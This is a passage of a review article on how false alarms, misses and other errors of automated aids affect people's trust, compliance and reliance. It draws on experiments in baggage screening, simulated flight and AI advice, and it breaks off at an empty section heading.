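# How the Type and Timing of an Automated System's Errors Affect Trust

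## What kinds of error can an automated aid make, and how is a fall in trust measured?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when they cannot be sure it will. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, first in industrial controllers and autopilots, then in warning systems, and now in AI programs that give advice. Both too much trust and too little do harm. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definition of trust dominates the field, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

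Trust usually falls after a system errs. How far it falls depends on what kind of error the person saw and when, but experiments on both factors have produced conflicting results. Some of the conflict is real, but some arises because researchers use the same words for different errors, or measure different things and call them all trust.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

An airport scanner that checks cabin bags for explosives might raise an alarm by drawing a red frame around anything suspicious, leaving a human screener to decide whether to search the bag. In signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines tell a signal from noise, each scan has one of four outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the bag contains explosives and a false alarm if it doesn't. The absence of an alarm is a miss if the bag contains explosives and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

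In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave professional screeners a simulated scanner with realistic error rates. Each screener judged 534 bags, 64 of which held a bomb. The scanner performed as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the bag | 48 hits | 16 misses |
| No bomb in the bag | 32 false alarms | 438 correct rejections |

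The scanner's hit rate is 48 out of 64, or 75%, and its false alarm rate is 32 out of 470, or about 7%. Its reliability, the share of all cases it gets right, is 91%. According to the same study, real scanners of the current standard have hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20%.

Miscues don't fit the table well. In a miscue, the scanner frames a harmless object while the dangerous one lies elsewhere in the same bag. The frame marks the wrong object, but a screener who sends the bag for a search is still right to do so. Huegli and colleagues found that screeners missed more knives when the scanner produced miscues, presumably because the red frame drew their eyes to the wrong place.

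Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain why it is hard for human screeners to reduce both missed threats and false alarms, and the same reasoning holds for machines. Every bag yields some amount of evidence that it is dangerous. Dangerous bags yield more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some harmless objects look like threats. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold above which the evidence counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bombs but also stops more harmless bags; at the extreme, the scanner flags everything, and the detection and false alarm rates both reach 100%. Raising it has the opposite effect. Only a sensor or algorithm that better separates the two ranges can reduce both errors together.

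The usual measure of that separation is sensitivity, written *d′*. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. An aid with 85% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d′* of 1.04 − (−1.28) = 2.32. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton designed four aids with about this sensitivity and different thresholds. The two right-hand columns below show how often each aid would be right if 50% of cases were dangerous and if 12% were, the share of bags with bombs in the airport experiment.

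| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Reliability, 50% dangerous | Reliability, 12% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| 85% | 10% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| 75% | 5% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| 67% | 3% | 82.0% | 93.4% |

The aid that alarms most readily has the best record when many cases are dangerous and the worst when few are, although the aid itself has not changed. Two systems described as "equally reliable" may therefore have shown their users different errors, and an experiment that compares false alarms with misses has to hold reliability constant by deliberately choosing the threshold and base rate.

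Outside the laboratory, designers usually prefer a low threshold, since a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search. A low threshold also produces frequent false alarms. Even in the simulated airport, only 48 of 80 alarms were true. This share is called the positive predictive value, and Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that it affects how readily screeners act on an alarm.

### Errors of the system and errors of the person

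Researchers also divide errors into commission and omission. In a commission error, the system produces a wrong output, such as a false alarm or bad advice. In an omission error, it fails to produce an output that it should have, as when the scanner lets a bomb through without an alarm. The distinction is slightly less clear for aids that display "No target" when they find nothing, because a miss then comes close to a false statement.

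An older line of research uses the same two words, "omission" and "commission", for errors that people make. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In their usage, a person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error by following the aid's wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

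Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this programme, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges were always accurate. On six of 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, against 0.18 for students who had no aid at all. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. (The aid was still worth having: its users responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, the others to about 84.)

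The system's error and the person's error are linked, but one can occur without the other. When the aid failed to prompt and a student noticed the gauge anyway, the system had made an omission error and the person had not. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, count a tool's false negatives and false positives separately from those of the person and tool together. Many papers are less careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, still follows the older usage, which defines omission and commission as errors of the person who uses the aid. In the study of trust, the system's error is the cause and the person's reaction is the effect, so "omission" and "commission" should describe the system's errors.

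Errors can also be divided into classification errors and recommendation errors. A classification error is a wrong judgement about the facts. Software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening, makes one when it marks healthy tissue as suspicious. A recommendation error is wrong advice about what to do, as when Skitka's aid told students to press a button that the gauges gave them no reason to press. The kind of mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues studied only marks areas for attention, and the clinician decides whether to recall the patient. If the software also advised a recall, one misreading could lead to both kinds of error.

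These divisions overlap. A false alarm is both a commission error and a classification error. Wrong advice is also a commission error, but the classification behind it may be correct, since a system can identify a disease and still propose the wrong treatment.

### Trust, dependence, compliance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas acting on a system's output, generally called dependence, is a behaviour. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs about the system to trust, then intention, then action. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" what people do. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt a system but leave it running because there is too much else to do.

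In 2001, Joachim Meyer divided dependence on warning systems into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the system signals one. Reliance means acting as if there is no problem when the system is silent. A screener who searches every flagged bag is high in compliance, and one who waves through every unflagged bag is high in reliance. The two need not change together, and a theory of why false alarms and misses have different effects builds on this. Alberdi and colleagues connect Meyer's terms with Skitka's, saying that undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance leads to errors of omission.

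AI research uses the word "reliance" much more loosely. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They use "reliance" to mean adopting the advice, whatever its content. "Over-reliance" is accepting wrong advice, and "under-reliance" is rejecting correct advice. A program that answers every question is never silent, so users cannot rely on its silence, as they do in Meyer's sense of the word. A fall in reliance reported in an AI paper is therefore nearly always a fall in dependence. Zuniga and colleagues mistakenly swap Meyer's two labels when summarising earlier work on alarms.

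### Three ways to measure a fall

The simplest method is a questionnaire at the end of the task. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) identify a 12-item checklist as the most frequently used published scale. Because it is long, researchers typically give it after a block of trials or at the very end. A single final rating cannot show a fall in trust, so the researcher has to compare it with an earlier rating, or with the ratings of people who saw different errors or none. A final rating also depends on memory and can be influenced by how the task turned out. Kohn and colleagues add that the checklist is biased towards positive answers and is less sensitive than some alternatives.

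If participants rate their trust after every trial, they don't have to recall it later. Researchers usually ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", or ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They can plot the answers as a curve, see the drop after a particular error, and use the area under the curve to summarize trust over the whole session. However, each question interrupts the work, and a single question may measure trust less reliably than a twelve-item questionnaire. Repeated ratings also let researchers test how trust relates to what the user does next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares the rating after one decision with the user's willingness to accept the AI's answer on the following one.

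The third method records what people do rather than what they report. For alarms, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) computes compliance as the share of the aid's alarms on which the person also judges the bag unsafe, and reliance as the share of its "No target" messages on which the person passes the bag. Studies of AI advice often measure agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Agreement is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a person who would have given the same answer alone counts as following the system. Measuring switching avoids this problem. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. To measure dependence, the researcher counts how often the person changes the first answer towards the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's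 review used this two-step procedure.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the size of the shift. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the usual formula for the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*)

The weight a person gives to advice is (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*), where *A* is the person's first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the final estimate. Someone who guesses 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it fully. Studies typically report a mean near 0.3, but the mean can hide how individuals behave. A person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising.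 Similarly, when the mean drops after an error, every user may have discounted the advice slightly, or a few may have abandoned it.

The three methods can give very different results for the same false alarm, as a made-up example shows. A screener checks ten bags with a scanner and rates it from 0 to 10 after each one. The rating is 8 for the first two bags. The scanner then flags the third bag, which turns out to be harmless, and the rating drops to 4. Over the next seven bags it recovers (4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7). The screener sends every flagged bag for a search throughout, because searches have no downside for the screener. The trial-by-trial ratings show a fall of four points, while a questionnaire after the tenth bag would show a fall of one point at most. Compliance is 100% both before and after the error, so it shows no fall.

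Real data show a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. In an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified screeners and students gave an X-ray aid ratings that were not significantly different, at 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale. Yet the screeners complied with 76% of its alarms and the students with 58%, and reliance was 96% against 88%. The groups were small, at 12 and 15 people for the behavioural measures, but the gaps were large. Students who rated the aid higher complied more, but ratings and compliance were unrelated among the screeners.

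Skitka's students showed a similar split between belief and action. They thought the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they obeyed roughly two thirds of the wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who trusted the system more also agreed with it more across the whole sample (a correlation of 0.43). Within each of three groups that saw different explanations, however, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.35 and a non-significant −0.17). The apparent relationship between trust ratings and behaviour therefore depends on whether the groups are pooled.

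An aid can also make errors without any detectable change in how people use it. The 60 students who used Zuniga and colleagues' four aids, whose false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 15%, responded to about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between aids. They had to keep a cursor on a moving box and switch windows when a tone signalled that a cart was ready. An unnecessary switch carried no significant penalty, so it made sense to answer the alarm however much they trusted it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the general point that people who trust an aid highly and people who hardly trust it can make the same decision to use it, so the decision alone does not show how much they trust it.

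Whether ratings or behaviour matter more depends on the question. If the concern is whether a bomb gets through, what the screener does matters more than what the screener feels. An experiment that finds lower ratings after false alarms does not contradict one that finds unchanged compliance. The two measure different things, so it is a mistake to count them as evidence on the same question.

### Calibration

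A fall in trust can be good if it improves calibration, the match between a person's trust or dependence and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Suppose a user expects an aid to be right 95% of the time, but it is right only 80% of the time. An error that lowers the expectation to 80% corrects the overtrust, but if the expectation falls to 60%, the user now distrusts the aid.

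Good calibration also requires the user to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which a match on average does not guarantee. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, a user who accepts 80 at random depends on the aid as often as it is right, but can expect to accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. Case-by-case calibration is hard to establish. In the X-ray study, the certified screeners' compliance of 76% and reliance of 96% were close to the aid's accuracy, which Chavaillaz and colleagues put at 75% for alarms and 100% for "No target" messages. Experience may have taught the screeners how far to depend on the aid, as Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest, but a screener who ignored it and simply recognised guns and knives would also have agreed with most of its alarms and nearly all of its "No target" messages.

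Lee and See add two finer properties of trust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; when it is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole, and it affects how users respond to different types of error. After a run of false alarms, a user with high specificity would doubt the scanner's alarms but still trust it when it gave no alarm, while a user with low specificity would begin to doubt it in both cases.

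## Why do false alarms and misses change behaviour in different ways?

Meyer's theory of compliance and reliance starts from the fact that a system can raise a false alarm only when it signals and can miss something only when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students judged visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to its accuracy, but kept responding to it even when its warnings were not valid. Meyer suggested that trust in warnings might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance, and analysed what each should depend on in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are true. A sensible user would therefore not let false alarms affect reliance, or misses affect compliance.

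### The two predictive values

Both shares come straight from the four outcomes of signal detection theory:

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

For the simulated airport scanner, the positive value is 0.60 and the negative value is 438/454, or 0.96. Both also depend on how common danger is. If *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then:

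positive predictive value = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

negative predictive value = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*)]

If a detector catches 90% of dangers and raises an alarm in 5% of safe cases, 95% of its alarms are true when half of all cases are dangerous. When one case in 100 is dangerous, only 15% of its alarms are true, but 99.9% of the cases in which it stays silent are safe. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems that warn of collisions.

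Each behaviour should depend on only one of the two predictive values. Suppose that a needless search causes a loss of *c* and a missed bomb causes a loss of *m*. After an alarm, searching the bag is worthwhile if PPV × *m* is greater than (1 − PPV) × *c*, where PPV is the positive predictive value. After silence, waving the bag through is worthwhile if NPV × *c* is greater than (1 − NPV) × *m*, where NPV is the negative predictive value.

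The argument concerns predictive values, which are not quite the same as error rates. If the airport scanner missed 32 bombs instead of 16 and raised the same 32 false alarms, its hits would drop from 48 to 32 and its positive predictive value from 0.60 to 0.50. Under the theory, a screener should then comply less. A clean test therefore has to change one predictive value while holding the other constant.

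When many alarms are false, people often respond late or not at all, even to true alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In Meyer's terms, compliance falls, but reliance should not change. Misses should instead reduce reliance. A user who expects them has to watch the raw data (the gauges or images that the aid monitors) whenever the aid is silent, which leaves less attention for anything else. Experimenters therefore often give people a second task and treat poor performance on it while the aid is silent as a sign of reduced reliance.

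### Simulated drone flights

Some of the first direct tests used flight simulators. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had participants steer a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems. According to a later report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), more misses reduced only reliance. More false alarms appeared to reduce both compliance and reliance, but the second task was not a sensitive enough measure to settle this.

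*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) added eye tracking. Thirty-nine student pilots flew with no aid, a perfect aid, or one of two faulty aids meant to sound an alert when a gauge showed a failure. Ten real failures occurred. One faulty aid produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm.

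Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6% of their looking time on the gauges, against 5.7% with the perfect aid and 13% with no aid. But when an alert came at a busy moment, they looked at the gauges after 4.0 seconds on average, about as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid (4.5 seconds). Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds. They also took about 18 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group to report a failure, although their first look came only 11.5 seconds later. Wickens and colleagues infer that they spent the rest of that extra time checking whether the alert was true.

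The results so far fit Meyer's theory well, but one fits less well. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent 11.3% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as those with the perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the aid in general. But some extra watching was reasonable, because the aid also missed a failure and the pilots knew only that it was imperfect and which kind of error its threshold made more likely.

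### An aid that never misses

Dixon and colleagues designed an experiment that removed that excuse. It included far more errors than the drone studies, and a second task that gave a continuous measure of performance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to add the thousands shown by a bar to the hundreds shown by a needle, then check whether the total was within a permitted range that changed on every trial. If it was outside the range, as it was on half of the trials, they had to press a key.

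One group of eight students had no aid. The other three groups of eight had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds. The aids performed as follows.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
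| False-alarm-prone aid | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Miss-prone aid | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Both faulty aids were right on 48 trials out of 80, a reliability of 60%. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect. A student who followed Meyer's theory perfectly would check every alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid and ignore the gauge when the aid was silent. With the miss-prone aid, the same student would act on every alarm immediately and watch the gauge when the aid was silent.

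The results were as follows. Sensitivity here is the *d′* of the student and the aid together.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
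| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

Misses did not visibly reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid agreed with every true alarm and responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid. False alarms did reduce compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid seldom ignored a true alarm, but they took about four times as long to respond, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their sensitivity was worse than that of students with no aid, mostly because of these wrong acceptances. Students who expected misses let only 5% of the aid's errors pass.

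*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) argues that many alarm experiments give people no way to check an alarm, so they can show distrust only by ignoring it. When people can check, they rarely ignore alarms and instead spend time verifying them.

The evidence on reliance comes from the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error from the start of each trial until a failure or an alarm occurred, a silent period of 5 to 12 seconds. Mean error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid. The paper reports 98 for students with no aid and 131 for those with the perfect aid, yet describes the perfect aid as a possible improvement. Lower error is better, so these two means are probably swapped. Either way, both groups tracked much better than students with the false-alarm-prone aid, and the result was the same in trials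 with no failure and no alarm. False alarms had apparently made people watch the gauge during silence, even though the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure.

This is the best-known evidence against independence, but it is not very strong. The groups had eight students each, and the researchers dropped one from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms disrupt a second task more than misses do. Agreement with correct silence was also almost the same with the false-alarm-prone aid as with the perfect one, at 92% and 93%. (A student who checks the gauge and finds nothing wrong also agrees with the aid, so agreement can't rule out extra checking.)

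The tracking result could also reflect preparation for the alarm rather than distrust of the silence. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. A student who expects an alarm at any moment, and knows it will need checking, has good reason to read the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that students took longer to decide after an alarm, whereas preparation should have made them faster. They also suggested that so many spoken alarms disrupted the joystick task, and that false alarms are easier to notice and so lower trust in the aid as a whole.

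### Aids that make both kinds of error

Most real systems produce both false alarms and misses, so Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested aids that made both errors. Sixty students viewed blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and searched them for a 3. Before each grid, the aid showed a red cue ("threat") or, instead of staying silent, a green one ("no threat"). The students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

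In two of the four groups, the positive predictive value was 0.75 or 0.95 while the negative predictive value stayed at 0.90. In the other two, the negative value was 0.75 or 0.95 while the positive value stayed at 0.90. The students also completed blocks of trials without cues, which let the researchers measure how far each cue moved a student's own threshold. The threshold, *c*, is:

*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

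A higher *c* means the student needs more evidence before reporting a threat. Compliance was *c* without cues minus *c* after a red cue, and reliance was *c* after a green cue minus *c* without cues. A score of zero means the cue did not change the student's threshold. Unlike agreement, both scores account for what the student would have done alone.

Compliance was clearly above zero in both groups in which the negative predictive value varied, and didn't differ significantly between them. Reliance, however, depended heavily on the positive predictive value. Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but not when only 75% were, even though 90% of green cues were still correct. This was a mistake, because in all four conditions they would have done better by copying the cue every time.

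A general loss of trust in a less accurate aid can't easily explain this result. Half of the images contained a target, so the overall reliability of the cues was about 81% for the worse aid and 92% for the better one, whichever predictive value varied. The same drop in reliability eliminated reliance when it came from false alarms but had no significant effect on compliance when it came from misses. The feedback showed both errors equally, so the asymmetry is harder to attribute to false alarms being easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. If so, any doubt about the aid would make them stop trusting an all-clear. The students won and lost the same number of points for either error, but the word "threat" on the button may have made a miss feel worse.

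Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in students' thresholds and response times. The students' subjective estimates showed no significant effect of the irrelevant predictive value for either reliance or compliance, so their behaviour did not match their stated judgements. The two papers share authors and a task, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence than as a finding and its replication. With 15 people in each group, a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone undetected.

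Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so if Meyer is right, compliance should fall and reliance should rise. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots who tracked a target while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events, and in another it made 16 false alarms and four misses. By the formulas above, the positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to 0.72 and the negative predictive value rose from 0.71 to 0.82. Compliance fell, as expected. Tracking improved, so in this case the benefit of fewer misses outweighed any harm the extra false alarms did to reliance.

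### Checking alarms and checking silence

Tracking error is only an indirect sign that someone is watching a gauge. Sanchez measured checking directly while participants drove a simulated harvesting vehicle for an hour. A tracking task kept them busy, and a collision warning turned red when it detected a deer. Drivers could see outside only while holding down the space bar, so every check left a record. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues later published the study as a journal article, *Understanding reliance on automation* (2014).

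Sixty younger and sixty older adults took part. The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. The warning system made ten false alarms for half of the participants and ten misses for the other half. Near the end of the error sequence it made one error of the opposite kind, which brought its reliability to 95.4%. Sanchez also gave both kinds of error the same penalty. A driver who swerved at a false alarm hit an obstacle, a driver who failed to see an unannounced deer hit the deer, and either collision lost the driver one acre of crop.

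Drivers who experienced false alarms checked much more often during alarms, while those who experienced misses checked much more often during silence. This pattern took time to develop. Among younger adults who experienced errors throughout the hour, the two groups checked alarms about equally often for the first 30 minutes. In the second half, those who experienced misses began to accept alarms without checking. The groups already differed in how often they checked during silence in the first half. Short experiments with only a few errors may therefore underestimate how well people learn to treat alarms and silence differently.

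These results are hard to explain if a single level of trust controls both behaviours. If it did, the group with less trust would check more in both situations. Instead, each group checked more in one situation and less in the other. Dixon and colleagues were cautious on this point because their main result was a single dissociation, in which false alarms affected both behaviours and misses affected only one. A single process could produce that pattern if errors reduced reliance more easily than compliance, but it could not easily produce the crossover in Sanchez's data. Age also affected only one of the behaviours, as older adults checked alarms more than younger adults did but didn't check more during silence.

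The study can't show whether false alarms leave reliance completely unaffected. Sanchez writes that false alarms increased reliance during silence, but the comparison is with drivers who experienced misses. No group had a warning system that made no errors, so drivers exposed to false alarms may still have checked more during silence than they would have with such a system.

The study also undermines Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms damage performance more than misses. In the vehicle simulation, drivers who experienced misses had more collisions and lost more acres through poor tracking than those who experienced false alarms, though on a finer measure of tracking the difference appeared only among the older adults. Sanchez attributes this to how often the alarm sounds. The alarm was silent for about three quarters of the hour in the vehicle, so having to check during silence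 was a heavy burden. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, so the burden came from checking alarms.

### Whether trust explains the behaviour

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest support for the view that compliance and reliance are independent. Eighty-eight people performed a simulated flight task and responded to a signalling system as a second task. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others, and everyone used it at both 90% and 60% reliability. The false alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

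Together with the earlier experiments, this supports only half of the independence claim. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance in the eye-tracking study, the gauge experiment, the digit search or the flight task. The claim that false alarms don't affect reliance has much weaker support. It failed in the digit search and probably in the gauge experiment, but held in the flight task. Compliance and reliance are different behaviours that respond to different errors, although both kinds of error seem to reduce reliance, at least under some conditions. Nobody has yet identified those conditions. The share of false alarms may be one of them, since reliance disappeared in the digit search when a quarter of the red cues were wrong but not when one in 20 was.

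Chancey and colleagues tested whether trust explains how false alarms affect compliance and how misses affect reliance. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Trust ratings accounted for at least part of the link between false alarms and lower compliance. For reliance, people watched more closely when the system missed more, but the evidence favoured the conclusion that this was not because they trusted it less.

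Chancey and colleagues proposed that trust matters only when a person faces a noticeable choice and has something at risk. An alarm presents such a choice because the person must decide whether to act on it, but silence often doesn't. Someone who knows that a system tends to miss things may get into the habit of glancing at the gauge, without asking each time whether to trust the system.

The role of trust also depended on risk. Participants rated three bases of trust: performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). In the high-risk group, ratings of purpose accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance. False alarms also affected reliance indirectly, through ratings of process, even though the false alarm rate had no significant overall effect on reliance. Neither link appeared in the low-risk group. So even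 the experiment that best supports independence provides some evidence that false alarms influence reliance, which the theory rules out.

Mediation analysis can't prove that trust caused the behaviour, because the researchers varied the errors and the risk but only measured trust. False alarms might lower a person's trust ratings and also teach the person to check alarms, without the lower trust causing the checking. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, Chancey (2013) concluded that other variables might predict people's responses better than trust does.

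## Do false alarms lower trust itself more than misses, or are they only easier to notice?

In many experiments on alarms, false alarms are easier to notice than misses. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge task, a student who heard a false alarm could look at the gauge and see that the aid was wrong, but could discover a miss only by checking the gauge without an alarm. If false alarms lower trust more in such a task, it may be because people mind them more or only because they notice more of them.

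### Noticing an error and minding it

According to the attention explanation, a false alarm and a miss do equal harm to trust once a person has noticed them, but false alarms are easier to notice. A tone or a red frame is meant to attract attention, so people tend to look at what set it off and find out if there is no danger. A miss gives no such prompt, so it can lower trust in the aid only if someone finds the danger unaided or hears about it later. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents, treats the underlying principle as a major finding of the field: how much an error stands out is directly related to how trustworthy people find the system.

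An error can hardly change people's behaviour if nobody notices it. The students who used Zuniga and colleagues' four aids could see the cart only by switching windows, and they were not alerted when an aid missed a ready cart. The aids missed between 9% and 33% of ready carts, yet students switched windows without a prompt about equally often with all four. Zuniga and colleagues thought that announcing the misses might have changed this, but they gave more weight to another explanation, that checking took little effort.

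According to the judgement explanation, false alarms lower trust more than misses even when both errors are equally easy to notice. An alarm is a claim that something is there, and people may blame an aid more for a false claim than for staying silent. Researchers sometimes describe the contrast as one between perceptual salience, which is how easily people see or hear an error, and cognitive salience, which is how strongly it registers as an error once they have perceived it.

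An experiment can separate the two explanations by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. If false alarms lower trust more only because they are easier to notice, both kinds of error should then lower trust by the same amount.

### X-ray screening with text messages

Rice and McCarley (2011) gave participants the same opportunity to learn of false alarms and misses in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use of an automated aid*. Young adults searched simulated X-ray images of baggage with the help of an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. The aid gave its judgement as a text message at the start of every trial, whether or not it had detected a target, so the two errors looked alike on the screen. A second message after every trial gave participants feedback on their response.

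In Experiment 1, people with the false-alarm-prone aid still performed worse and used the aid less than people with the miss-prone aid. Differences in visibility can't explain that result.

The simple contrast between a statement and a silence can't explain the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses either. The aid gave a message on every trial, so a miss was a false statement too. The two errors still differed in content, since a false alarm wrongly reported a target and a miss wrongly reported that there was none. Rice and McCarley concluded that false alarms and misses differ in cognitive salience, regardless of how they look.

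In Experiment 2, the gap between the two kinds of error shrank when the researchers presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements. This fits the judgement explanation, since the aid no longer made a false claim. But a neutral message also pushes people less towards the wrong answer, and they might have performed better for that reason alone, without thinking any better of the aid. The gap also didn't close completely, so explicit wording can't account for all of it.

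The main finding has been hard to repeat. McCarley tried again with a different colleague in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018), which also tested a possible cause. People who are reluctant to report a target might reject a false-alarm-prone aid because it often disagrees with them. The study used a points system to make some participants readier to report targets and others more reluctant, and gave them an aid prone to either false alarms or misses.

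The match between person and aid made no difference, and neither accuracy nor response times showed a general disadvantage for false alarms. People did report targets faster with the miss-prone aid, regardless of what the points encouraged, as Meyer's theory predicts. Bartlett (2018) concludes in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the thesis that contains this experiment, that the effect may be less robust than it had seemed. The aid was right 95% of the time, so participants had few errors to react to, and a less reliable aid might have produced a clearer difference. Still, because one of the original researchers failed to replicate it, Experiment 1 is weak evidence for a general claim.

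### Drone collisions and trust ratings

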